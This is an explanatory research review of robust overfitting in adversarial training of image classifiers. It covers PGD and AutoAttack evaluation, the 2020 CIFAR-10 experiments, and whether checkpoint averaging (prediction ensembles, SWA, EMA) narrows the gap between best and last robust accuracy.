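# Robust overfitting in adversarial training and whether checkpoint ensembles remove it

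## Adversarial training and the ways of combining checkpoints

Adversarial training makes an image classifier more resistant to deliberate tampering with its input. Before each training step, an attack program slightly alters the images to make the classifier err, and the classifier then learns from the altered images and their correct labels. This works up to a point, but late in training the classifier usually keeps improving against attacks on its training images while getting worse against attacks on new ones. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) called this decline robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. Training code saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints, along the way. One possible remedy that takes little extra computation is to combine several checkpoints from a single run into one classifier, called a self-ensemble. Whether this removes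 the overfitting is an open question.

### Adversarial examples and the limit on their size

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also cause errors in a second network trained on different images. An input altered in this way is called an adversarial example.

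Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simple reason why tiny changes are enough to fool a classifier. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of its inputs, and an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises the sum. The sum then grows by ε times the average size of a weight times the number of inputs, so tiny changes to many inputs can add up to a large one. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives the attacker 3,072 numbers to change.

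The change must be limited, or the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else. The usual limit for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. A digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so this limit lets the attacker change any number of pixels, moving each value up or down by at most eight levels. A value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere between 112 and 128. Papers write this limit as ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where δ is the change to the image and ‖δ‖∞ is the size of its largest entry.

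Eight levels is about 3% of the range, which is small but not always invisible. In the human trial in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), observers recognised altered images over 80% of the time at this limit, so 8/255 is better seen as a shared convention than as the threshold of human sight.

### The training objective and the PGD step

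Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left( \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right)$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label and ε for the limit on changes to the image. L is the loss, which is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and 𝔼 is the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximum by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most. The trainer solves the outer minimum by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. The worst change shifts with every update to the weights, so the attack has to run again on every batch of images.

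Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks inside the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by starting an attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended on different peaks, but the loss was very similar at each. They argued from this that an ordinary gradient method comes close enough to the exact solution.

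That method is projected gradient descent, or PGD, and its update is

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}_{\pm\epsilon}\left( \delta + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\, \nabla_x L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y) \right)$$

The attack runs as follows.

1. Pick a random starting change δ within the limit.
2. Run the model on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each colour value, which gives the direction in which that value should move to raise the loss.
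3. Ignore the size of the gradient, keep only its sign, and move every colour value by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Pull back any value that has gone past the limit, and keep all values inside the legal range of 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from the second step.

Suppose a colour value is 120, it can change by at most 8 levels, each step is 2 levels, and the random start puts it at 125. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 127, then to 129, which is clipped to 128. It stays there unless the gradient changes sign. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each, so a value could move up to 14 levels within a window 16 levels wide.

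After the attack, the trainer takes a normal gradient step on the weights using the attacked images. Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network, so a seven-step attack plus one weight update takes roughly eight times as much compute as ordinary training. A remedy that gets better results from a completed run is therefore attractive.

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced an attack that needs less computation than PGD. It takes a single step of size ε along the sign of the gradient. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on this attack with a large ε, the networks fitted that attack and had no robustness to PGD. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on that image and on an attacked copy.

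### Why a weak attack overstates robustness

Researchers report two numbers for a finished model. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under attack. Every published robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true value, because a better attack might succeed on images where the one used failed.

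The bound can be loose. A single network from Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on clean CIFAR-10 images, 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD, and 45.8% under 20 steps (PGD-20).

Adding steps does not always help, either. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss it usually maximizes. When a model is almost certain of the correct label, the gradient of that loss shrinks towards zero, and computer arithmetic can round it to exactly zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to move in. Multiplying the model's raw outputs by a large constant produces this effect without changing its predictions, so a model can look robust merely because it is very confident.

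Their answer, AutoAttack, bundles four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD that halves its own step size when progress stalls, using the cross-entropy loss;
- the same procedure with a loss that does not depend on the scale of the model's outputs, aimed in turn at nine wrong classes;
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the decision;
- Square Attack, which uses random search and needs no gradients at all.

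An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran the bundle on 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. One CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 31.4% scored 89.48% under the cross-entropy attack alone and zero under the full bundle.

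Models from plain adversarial training hold up much better. The network that Mądry and colleagues released fell from a published 47.04% to 44.04%. But a difference of a few points can still change a conclusion. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) tested stopping the attack early on some images during training. This barely lowered robust accuracy under 10-step PGD, from 53.58% to 53.22%, but lowered it by about two and a half points under AutoAttack, from 48.51% to 46.04%. A checkpoint average could in principle mislead in the same way, by changing how confident the model is, so a result that rests on PGD-20 alone deserves some suspicion.

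AutoAttack remains the standard test. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports it alongside PGD-20, and RobustBench, the main public leaderboard, ranks models by it. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 98 CIFAR-10 models on RobustBench at the 8/255 perturbation limit. These models have an average robust accuracy of 53.44%. The best has 75.28%, with 93.6% on clean images.

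### Three ways to combine checkpoints

The most direct combination is a prediction ensemble. It keeps k models separate, runs each of them on the image and averages the probabilities they assign to every label:

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} p(y \mid x, \theta_i)$$

An ensemble of k checkpoints from one run requires no extra training, only disk space to store them. At test time, each image needs k passes through a network instead of one. A fair attack also needs k times as much computation, because it has to take gradients through all the members at once.

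There is some reason to expect only modest gains from checkpoint ensembles. In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained two networks from different random starts and averaged their predictions. Under 500 steps of PGD, the pair reached 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 44% for a single network. When they instead attacked and trained the pair as one model from the start, it reached 52%. Most of the benefit therefore came from joint training, which saved checkpoints have not had. Checkpoints from one run are also likely to be more alike than two separately trained networks, and so to share more mistakes.

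Weight averaging avoids the cost at test time by averaging the weights themselves, which leaves a single network of the original size. Stochastic weight averaging, or SWA, gives all its members equal weight. Izmailov, Podoprikhin and colleagues (2018), in *Averaging Weights Leads to Wider Optima and Better Generalization*, compute it as a running average, so that nobody has to store the old checkpoints:

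$$w_{\mathrm{SWA}} \leftarrow \frac{n \cdot w_{\mathrm{SWA}} + w}{n+1}$$

Here w is the newest checkpoint and n is the number already in the average. The user chooses when to start averaging and how often to add a checkpoint, typically once per epoch (one pass through the training data). The starting point matters a good deal for robust overfitting because, if averaging begins after the decline has set in, every checkpoint in the average is already overfitted.

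Averaging the weights of checkpoints from one run can work because the checkpoints lie close together. Two networks from different random starts can behave alike with completely different weights, and their average is usually useless because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Izmailov and colleagues found that with a fairly high learning rate (the size of each weight update), ordinary training, without attacks, moves the weights around the edge of a region of good weights, and that their average lands nearer the middle. The averaged model often had a slightly higher training loss than the last checkpoint but a lower test error.

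An exponential moving average, or EMA, also keeps one running copy of the weights, but it gradually forgets the old ones:

$$w_{\mathrm{EMA}} \leftarrow \beta \cdot w_{\mathrm{EMA}} + (1-\beta) \cdot w$$

The new average is the decay β times the old average plus (1 − β) times the current weights. With a decay of 0.999 and an update at every training step, the weights from 1,000 steps ago count for about 37% as much as the current ones. Morales-Brotons, Vogels and Hendrikx (2024), in *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning*, give 0.9 to 0.9999 as the usual range for the decay. They also found that updating the average once every 16 steps worked as well as updating it at every step.

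During training, both kinds of weight average need only a little extra arithmetic and memory for one more set of weights. At test time, each uses the same memory and compute as one ordinary model.

Averaging checkpoint weights causes a problem with batch-normalisation layers, which most image classifiers contain. These layers rescale the signals inside the network using their mean and spread, and record running values of both during training for use at test time. The network with averaged weights was never run during training, so it has no recorded values of its own. The last checkpoint's values describe a different network. Averaging the values from all the combined checkpoints does not give the exact values either, because the signals in deeper layers do not change in proportion to the weights.

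The fix is to run the training data once through the averaged network and recompute the statistics. Morales-Brotons and colleagues found that, in ordinary training on CIFAR-100, a set like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, averages with very slow decay failed outright without this step and recovered full performance with it. A poor result for a long average may therefore come from incorrect statistics rather than from averaging itself. A prediction ensemble avoids this problem because each member keeps its own statistics.

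### The best-last gap

The best-last gap measures robust overfitting as the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint minus that of the last one. Rice and colleagues used essentially this measure, but with error rates, and they averaged the last value over the final five epochs to reduce noise. Choosing the best checkpoint on the test images somewhat overstates its accuracy, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck. Choosing it on a separate validation set avoids this.

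A combined model also has a gap between its best and last robust accuracy. To measure it, one can average all checkpoints up to each epoch, test the result, and plot its curve next to that of the ordinary run. Combining checkpoints can raise the best robust accuracy, narrow the gap, or do both, but only a narrower gap counts as removing overfitting.

Some invented numbers show why the distinction matters.

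| Model | Best robust accuracy | Last robust accuracy | Best-last gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 52% | 44% | 8 points |
| Average with a higher peak | 55% | 47% | 8 points |
| Average with a flat ending | 52% | 51% | 1 point |
| Average with a low peak | 46% | 44% | 2 points |

The average with a higher peak is a better model than the ordinary run, because its whole accuracy curve is three points higher. But it still loses eight points between its best epoch and its last, as its members do, so it has not reduced overfitting. If a paper reported only the final accuracies, the rise from 44% to 47% could be mistaken for a reduction in overfitting.

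The average with a flat ending does not improve peak robust accuracy, since stopping training at the right moment gives 52% without it. It does remove nearly all of the later decline, so the choice of when to stop hardly matters. The average with a low peak also has a small gap between peak and final robust accuracy, but only because it never became very robust. The gap therefore always needs to be read together with the peak. With an EMA, part of a narrow gap may also just be delay, because a slow average lags behind the training run.

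### Comparing numbers from different papers

The work of Pang and colleagues is a strong reason not to rank the gaps and peaks from every paper together. They noticed that the code for TRADES and the code of Rice and colleagues differed slightly in the random start of the attack, in how batch normalisation behaved during the attack, and in weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step. On CIFAR-10, these two slightly different settings shifted robust accuracy by about 5 points.

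Weight decay alone had a large effect on robust accuracy. With the same architecture, a large network called WRN-34-10, robust accuracy under 10-step PGD was 49.45% at a weight decay of 0.0001, 52.08% at 0.0002 and 56.60% at 0.0005. All three values were in common use. Clean accuracy varied by no more than 0.3 points, so the usual check of clean accuracy would not have revealed the problem. A difference this large in robust accuracy could easily obscure a three-point gain from checkpoint averaging.

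The gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints depends on training settings at least as much as the peak does. Pang and colleagues listed the settings of 21 adversarial training methods, which trained for anywhere from 30 to 300 epochs. Rice and colleagues trained for 200 epochs, while the TRADES code stopped at epoch 76, one epoch after it lowered the learning rate, so its last checkpoint had almost no time to overfit. Lower weight decay also made overfitting start earlier. The most reliable comparison is therefore between a combined model and its own members, taken from the same run and tested under the same attack.

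## The 2020 experiments that identified robust overfitting

In ordinary deep learning, people usually train for as long as they can. Even after a network fits its training images perfectly, it still tends to classify new images well, and its test error keeps falling or levels off. Rice and colleagues found that in adversarial training, training this long can increase the network's error on adversarial test images.

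### The decline on CIFAR-10

In their main experiment, they repeated the CIFAR-10 training of Mądry and colleagues with a Wide ResNet 28 layers deep and ten times as wide as the basic version. They trained it for 200 epochs at the 8/255 limit, using a PGD attack with ten steps of 2/255 each. They started the learning rate at 0.1 and divided it by ten at epochs 100 and 150.

In the 2020 experiments, robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) on the CIFAR-10 test images fell to 43.2% just after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to an average of 51.4% over the last five epochs. Error on the attacked training images kept falling throughout. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, so the best checkpoint correctly classified about 5,680 of them under attack, while the checkpoints from the last five epochs averaged about 820 fewer.

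Anyone watching only clean images would have missed this. Clean error improved slightly over the same stretch, from 13.9% to 13.4%.

### Four datasets and two kinds of limit

Rice and colleagues then looked for the decline on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which has far more photographs, at larger sizes, in 1,000 classes. They also tried limiting the Euclidean length, or ℓ2 norm, of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With an ℓ2 limit of 128/255, an attacker can change one colour value by 128 levels, or all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by about 2.3 levels each.

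| Dataset | Limit | Best robust error | Last robust error | Best-last gap | Clean error, best to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% | 6.6 | 10.2% to 10.0% |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 1.2 | 7.2% to 7.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% | 8.2 | 13.9% to 13.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 2.7 | 11.3% to 11.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% | 6.7 | 47.3% to 45.9% |
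| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 5.7 | 37.5% to 39.9% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% | 22.8 | 37.0% to 50.5% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, probably 3 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 31.8 | 40.1% to 63.2% |

Every row has a gap, but the sizes differ a lot. The ℓ2 limit gave the smaller gap on all three smaller datasets, perhaps because it restricts the attacker more. Consistent with this explanation, *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that in CIFAR-10 training, the decline is less pronounced at an ℓ∞ limit of 2 levels than at limits of 4, 6 or 8.

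The ImageNet rows are much weaker evidence than the others. Rice and colleagues took two robust models that another group had released and continued training them. For the ℓ∞ model, the extra training first lowered robust error from 66.4% to 62.7% and only later raised it. Its error in the last five epochs had a standard deviation of almost nine points. Clean error also rose steeply, which did not happen on CIFAR-10, so general instability may account for part of the increase in robust error. (The paper gives the ℓ2 limit for ImageNet as 76/255, 128/255 and 3 in different places. Only 3 fits well with the attack it describes, which takes seven steps of size 0.5.) The direction of the ImageNet result is believable, but the sizes of the increases, 22.8 and 31.8 points, deserve little weight.

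On SVHN, the decline began before any cut in the learning rate, so a sudden cut is not necessary for robust overfitting. Under the ℓ2 limit, the decline began after the ninth epoch. The SVHN runs started at a learning rate of 0.01, which the CIFAR runs reached only after their first cut. Rice and colleagues suggested that overfitting sets in once the learning rate is below some threshold.

Robustness also declined with other training methods on CIFAR-10. With TRADES at the 8/255 limit, robust error rose from a best of 45.0% to 50.6%. When training used a one-step attack, it rose from 53.7% to 59.8%.

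One-step training has another known failure, catastrophic overfitting, in which the model abruptly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Rice and colleagues encountered it at the recommended step size of 10/255 and avoided it by reducing the step to 7/255, but the slower decline of robust overfitting still occurred. A multi-step attack on the training images easily distinguishes the two, because a model with catastrophic overfitting fails it, while a model with robust overfitting does very well and fails only on new images.

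### Stopping early

The obvious remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint. Doing so recovered a few points of robustness and also changed the ranking of training methods.

TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, and researchers generally saw it as a substantial advance over plain PGD training. Rice and colleagues took the best checkpoint from a plain PGD run with the same architecture and tested it against the same 20-step attack. Its robust error was 42.3%, slightly lower than that of TRADES. Much of the apparent advance therefore came from stopping the TRADES run early.

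They also ran TRADES to the end of the longer schedule, and its robust error rose from 44.1% to 50.6%. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, the best TRADES checkpoint had an error of 45.0%, and they gave the same final figure of 50.6%. The gap is therefore 6.5 points using the first figure for the best checkpoint, or 5.6 using the second. TRADES avoided this rise in error in only one of four combinations of network and schedule, which was a smaller network, a ResNet-18, on the original 100-epoch schedule.

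To avoid choosing a checkpoint by its test score, Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 of the CIFAR-10 training images and picked the checkpoint that did best on those. With a ResNet-18, the chosen checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, against 46.7% for the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error. This gap is surprisingly small, given that one model's error rate measured on 1,000 images has a sampling error of about 1.6 points. Comparing checkpoints on the same images presumably helps, since an image that is hard for one is usually hard for the others.

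Early stopping avoids robust overfitting without curing it, and gives up any other gains that later training would have brought. Because it requires no extra training, it is the right baseline for combined checkpoints. A self-ensemble that beats the last checkpoint of its run may still be worse than the best single checkpoint.

### Gentler learning-rate schedules

On CIFAR-10 the decline follows an abrupt cut in the learning rate, so a gentler cut might prevent it. Rice and colleagues tried four alternatives with a ResNet-18:

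- small cuts of 0.01 every 50 epochs, from 0.1 down to 0.01, over 500 epochs;
- a straight-line fall from 0.1 to 0.01 between epochs 100 and 150;
- a smooth cosine curve from 0.1 to zero over 200 epochs;
- a single cycle that climbs from zero to 0.2 and then falls back to zero.

All four runs overfitted, but their curves were smoother. None of their best checkpoints was as good as the abrupt schedule's. The cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training, but extending it to 300 epochs made both the best and the last checkpoint worse.

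A short cycle avoided overfitting in one-step training. After 50 epochs it finished at 53.22% robust error, about as good as the best checkpoint of the 200-epoch run. Fewer epochs left the model undertrained, and more brought the overfitting back, so this approach amounts to early stopping with the stopping time built into the schedule.

They also tuned the abrupt schedule. The standard version, which cuts the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 at epoch 100, had a best robust error of 46.7%. Cutting at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 gave between 46.9% and 47.4%. Cutting to 0.006 gave 46.0%, while cutting only to 0.05 gave 49.3%. It is hard to prevent robust overfitting by changing the schedule, because the low learning rate that produces the best checkpoint is also where the overfitting starts.

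### Penalties, altered images and extra data

Rice and colleagues next tried standard remedies for overfitting, again with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at the 8/255 limit. For each remedy, they searched over settings and reported the best setting.

| Remedy | Best robust error | Last robust error | Best-last gap | Last clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on 1,000 held-out images | 46.7% | 46.9% | 0.2 | 18.2% |
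| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 | 15.9% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 | 15.7% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 16.8% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 | 23.3% |
| Extra pseudo-labelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 | 23.0% |

For early stopping, the "last" figure is that of the checkpoint the held-out images selected.

The ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the weights' absolute values to the loss, and the ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, adds the sum of their squares. Mild penalties did not remove the overfitting. Strong penalties did, but only by constraining the model so much that it could no longer fit the training images, which left its training and test errors equally high.

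The paper's main table mistakenly repeats the last robust error, 55.2, as the gap in the ℓ2 row. The correct gap is 55.2 − 46.4 = 8.8, which also appears in a fuller table in the appendix. However, that table lists the last robust error as 51.4%, which would make the gap 5.0. The 55.2% figure appears in three places, so 8.8 is more likely, but the penalty failed in either case.

Cutout blanks out a square patch of each training image. Larger patches slowed the decline without stopping it, and the best setting was a patch 14 pixels wide. Mixup trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Its gap of 2.8 points overstates the decline, because its curves were noisy and robust test error kept drifting down as training went on. Even at its best checkpoint, neither method improved much on early stopping alone. Later experiments found that altering the training images helps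 more when the weights are also averaged.

Extra data was the exception, with the best checkpoint reaching 40.2% robust error, 6.5 percentage points lower than early stopping on the original data. Rice and colleagues filled half of every training batch with images from a set of 500,000 additional small images, using labels assigned by an ordinary classifier (pseudo-labels). Each epoch also required twice as much computation.

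The gap of 6.9 points in that run comes mostly from fluctuation between epochs rather than overfitting. When Rice and colleagues smoothed the test curve, it was fairly flat. Individual epochs varied within a range of almost ten points, so the best of them stood well above the average of the last five. The model itself must have changed a good deal from one epoch to the next, because the sampling error with 10,000 test images is only about half a point.

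The gap in robust test accuracy between the best and last checkpoints has a weakness as a measure of overfitting. A noisy run has a large gap even when accuracy isn't trending downward, and averaging neighbouring checkpoints could shrink the gap just by damping the noise. Showing that averaging reduces overfitting requires the accuracy curve for the whole run.

### Why double descent does not explain it

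Researchers often cite double descent to explain why large networks do not overfit in ordinary training. In double descent, test error falls as a model grows, rises when the model is about large enough to fit the training data, and then falls again. Longer training, like a larger model, allows a closer fit to the training data. One possible explanation of robust overfitting is therefore that it is the rise in the middle of this curve, and that a sufficiently large network would get past it.

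Rice and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of many widths, up to 20 times the basic width. The robust error of the fully trained models followed a double-descent curve and kept falling beyond a width factor of 5. But every network had higher robust error at the end of training than at its best checkpoint. The error rose from 43.2% to 51.4% at a width factor of 10 and from 41.8% to 48.8% at a width factor of 20, increases of 8.2 and 7.0 points.

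Larger networks are more robust at both their best and last checkpoints, while longer training makes networks of any size less robust. If double descent explained this decline, the widest networks should have escaped it, but they declined too. The gap between the best and last checkpoints was slightly smaller at width 20, though not by enough to support a conclusion.

### What remained unexplained

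More than 75 trained models support the finding that robust accuracy declines late in training, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one setup. Classical statistics would predict that larger models overfit more, but here they did better. Long training also hurt robust accuracy, although it is usually harmless in deep learning. Rice and colleagues did not explain why a low learning rate sets off the decline, or why clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not decline too. Later experiments investigated the cause.

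The experiments also used PGD, with no equivalent of AutoAttack. A stronger attack would probably raise the error of both the best and the last checkpoint, but not necessarily by the same amount, so the 8.2-point gap between them could differ under another attack. The experiments did not test any remedy that combined checkpoints.

### Language models

Outside images, the most direct evidence comes from Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained two language models, BERT and the more recent DeBERTa, on two tasks that involve classifying short texts: labelling film reviews as positive or negative (the SST-2 dataset) and sorting news items into four topics. An attacker cannot change a word by a small amount, so adversarial training for text usually alters the lists of numbers the model uses to represent words. Zhu and Rao used three such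 methods, FreeLB, TAVAT and InfoBERT, each with ten attack steps.

In 100-epoch runs with BERT on the film reviews, the loss on attacked training texts fell to nearly zero within a few epochs, while the loss on attacked test texts rose from early on. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, robustness first improves for 100 epochs or more. A likely reason is that these models had already learned most of what they needed from huge amounts of text, so they could fit a small new dataset quickly. Zhu and Rao attributed the effect to memorisation of the attacked training data.

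Their evidence is weaker than the evidence for images. They relied mainly on the loss, which can rise without more mistakes if the model grows more confident in the same wrong answers. They ran each setting once, and their tables don't include the gap between the best and last checkpoints.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, did not help. At rates up to 0.4, robust test loss still rose. At rates of 0.7 and above it fell, but robust accuracy was poor. Weight decay failed too, at strengths from 0.01 to 100. The method that worked was flooding, which replaces the training loss J with

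$$|J - b| + b$$

where b is a small constant. Once the loss drops below b, training pushes it back up, so the model never fits the attacked data completely. With b = 0.1, robust test loss stayed low over the whole run and accuracy under PGD improved.

The benefit of flooding carried over only partly to TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. On the film reviews, flooding raised robust accuracy from 8.94% to 11.93% for FreeLB but lowered it from 14.56% to 11.24% for TAVAT. On the test set of 872 sentences, that means FreeLB classified 26 more sentences correctly under attack and TAVAT 29 fewer. On the news items, FreeLB and InfoBERT gained a little and TAVAT lost 4.5 points. For text, less overfitting to PGD does not reliably mean more robustness to the attacks that people would actually use.

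### Transformers for images

More recent work has studied vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and use attention layers to relate them. *SAFER* (Gopal, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes these models as particularly prone to adversarial overfitting because they have many weights and a complex design. Its method estimates how sharply the adversarial loss rises when each layer's weights change slightly. It then retrains only the most sensitive layers, about 5% of them, in a way that favours flat regions of the loss, and freezes the rest. The paper reports that clean and robust accuracy typically both rose by around 5%, and by up to 20% in some cases. These gains are consistent with the idea that the full model overfits, but higher final accuracy doesn't by itself show that the gap narrowed.

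Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, went further by choosing individual weights to update. They started from ViT-B, a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet, and adversarially trained it on CIFAR-10. Updating only 3.6% of its weights gave higher robust accuracy under four attacks, including AutoAttack, than updating all of them.

Training fewer weights may well have limited memorisation. But Wang and colleagues trained for just 40 epochs and first cut the learning rate at epoch 35, which left five epochs for a decline like the one on CIFAR-10 to develop. The sparse method's advantage may equally come from leaving most of the pretrained weights intact. On two other transformers, it came close to full training but did not beat it.

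A related problem appears in models that match images with text. *Learning What Not to Learn* (2026) studies adversarial prompt tuning, which leaves such a model unchanged and trains only a few vectors that replace a written prompt. This improves robustness on the classes seen in training but leads to what the paper calls "robust generalization overfitting". That problem seems to concern transfer to new classes, whereas Rice and colleagues measured robustness on new images of the same classes, so the two effects may have different causes.

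There is also a theoretical result on the other side. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, proved that a simplified two-layer transformer can fit its attacked training data almost perfectly and still be robust on new data. In their setup, one patch of each image carries a signal of strength ‖μ‖ that reveals the class, and the other patches contain random noise with spread σ. The attacker can change each patch by at most τ. Given enough training data relative to the noise, and an attack not too large for the signal, their bound on the robust test error simplifies to

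$$\text{robust test error} \le \exp\left(-C\,\frac{(\|\mu\|-\tau)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where C is a positive constant. The fraction compares the signal that remains after the attack with the noise. When the signal is strong, the bound is close to zero. As τ approaches ‖μ‖, the bound rises to 1 and guarantees nothing.

So a close fit to attacked training data isn't necessarily harmful in itself, and the danger grows with the size of the attack, much as it does on CIFAR-10. But real photographs are far messier than one clean signal patch among noise. The theorem also bounds the error only at the end of training, so an earlier checkpoint could still have been better.

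## Experiments on what causes robust overfitting

Rice and colleagues left the cause of robust overfitting open. Other researchers have since looked for it by changing the labels, removing some of the training images, or stopping the network from fitting certain images too closely, and checking whether the overfitting went away. The cause matters for self-ensembles because averaging can only cancel damage that differs from one checkpoint to the next.

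### Memorised labels

Image classifiers usually train on one-hot labels, which give one class a probability of 100% and all the others zero. Adversarial training gives the attacked version of each image the same label as the original. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) argued in *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* that these labels are too certain for some images. A cat that already looks a little like a dog may look about equally like both after an attack, so "100% cat" is wrong for the attacked image. Early in training, the network cannot fit such images. It memorises them once the learning rate drops, and on this account that is when robustness on new images starts to fall.

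They first checked whether a network can memorise attacked images. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label, so the network could fit the labels only by memorising individual images. A large network trained with TRADES still matched the random labels on almost 100% of the attacked training images. Plain PGD training failed, which they attributed to unstable gradients, but it succeeded once they started with the loss on unaltered images and phased in the attacks. Weight decay, dropout and data augmentation did little to prevent memorisation.

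They then offered two observations in support of their explanation. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the attack limit was small, which makes sense if a weak attack leaves the label correct. Second, how hard an image was to learn depended mostly on the image, not the network. They trained two networks from different random starts and ranked all training images by their loss under attack. The rankings had a Kendall coefficient of 0.85, which means the two networks agreed on which image was harder for about 92% of pairs. Neither observation shows that memorised labels cause robust overfitting, though. A weaker attack also makes the whole task easier, which could explain the first observation.

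Their remedy is better evidence. It is called temporal ensembling, and it keeps a running average p of the network's past predictions for each training image x:

$$p \leftarrow 0.9\,p + 0.1\,f(x)$$

The training loss on the attacked version x′ then gets an extra term that penalises any departure from this average:

$$L(f(x'),\,y) + w\,\|f(x') - \hat{p}\|^2$$

Here p̂ is the average rescaled to sum to one, and w sets the strength of the penalty. If the network's predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden rise in confidence. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the gap in robust accuracy between the best and last checkpoints shrank from 7.72 points to 0.96 under ten-step PGD, and from 5.90 to 0.97 under AutoAttack. The best AutoAttack accuracy also rose from 47.74% to 50.59%, so a lower peak does not explain the smaller gap.

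Label smoothing, which lowers the correct class's target probability by the same small amount for every image, narrowed the PGD gap only to 4.80 points. This suggests that it matters which images get softer labels. But temporal ensembling restrains the network on every image to some degree, so its success cannot prove that the hard images caused the overfitting.

### Low-quality images

One can test that more directly by removing the hard images. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*, did so. (This is Chengyu Dong. The lead author of the memorisation paper is Yinpeng Dong.) They scored each training image by its learning stability, the share of epochs in which the network classified its attacked version correctly:

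$$s(x) = \frac{\text{epochs in which } x+\delta \text{ is classified correctly}}{\text{all epochs}}$$

Each image's score is the fraction of epochs in which the network classifies it correctly, so an image it gets right in 150 of 200 epochs scores 0.75. The ranking of images by this score was similar across random starts, training methods and architectures. The lowest-scoring images looked ambiguous, although manual inspection suggested that they were not simply mislabelled.

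Dong, Liu and Shang split the CIFAR-10 training set into high-scoring and low-scoring halves with balanced classes, and adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each. The model trained on the high-scoring half showed almost no robust overfitting, while the one trained on the low-scoring half showed far more. The first result is surprising because a smaller training set normally makes overfitting worse.

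They also removed images step by step, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The decline on CIFAR-10 disappeared after about 30% of the images were gone with PGD training, and after about 50% with TRADES. When they removed images at random, the decline usually remained prominent at every size of training set. The TRADES result fits slightly poorly with their suggestion that TRADES already puts less pressure on low-quality images, since it should then need fewer removals than PGD training.

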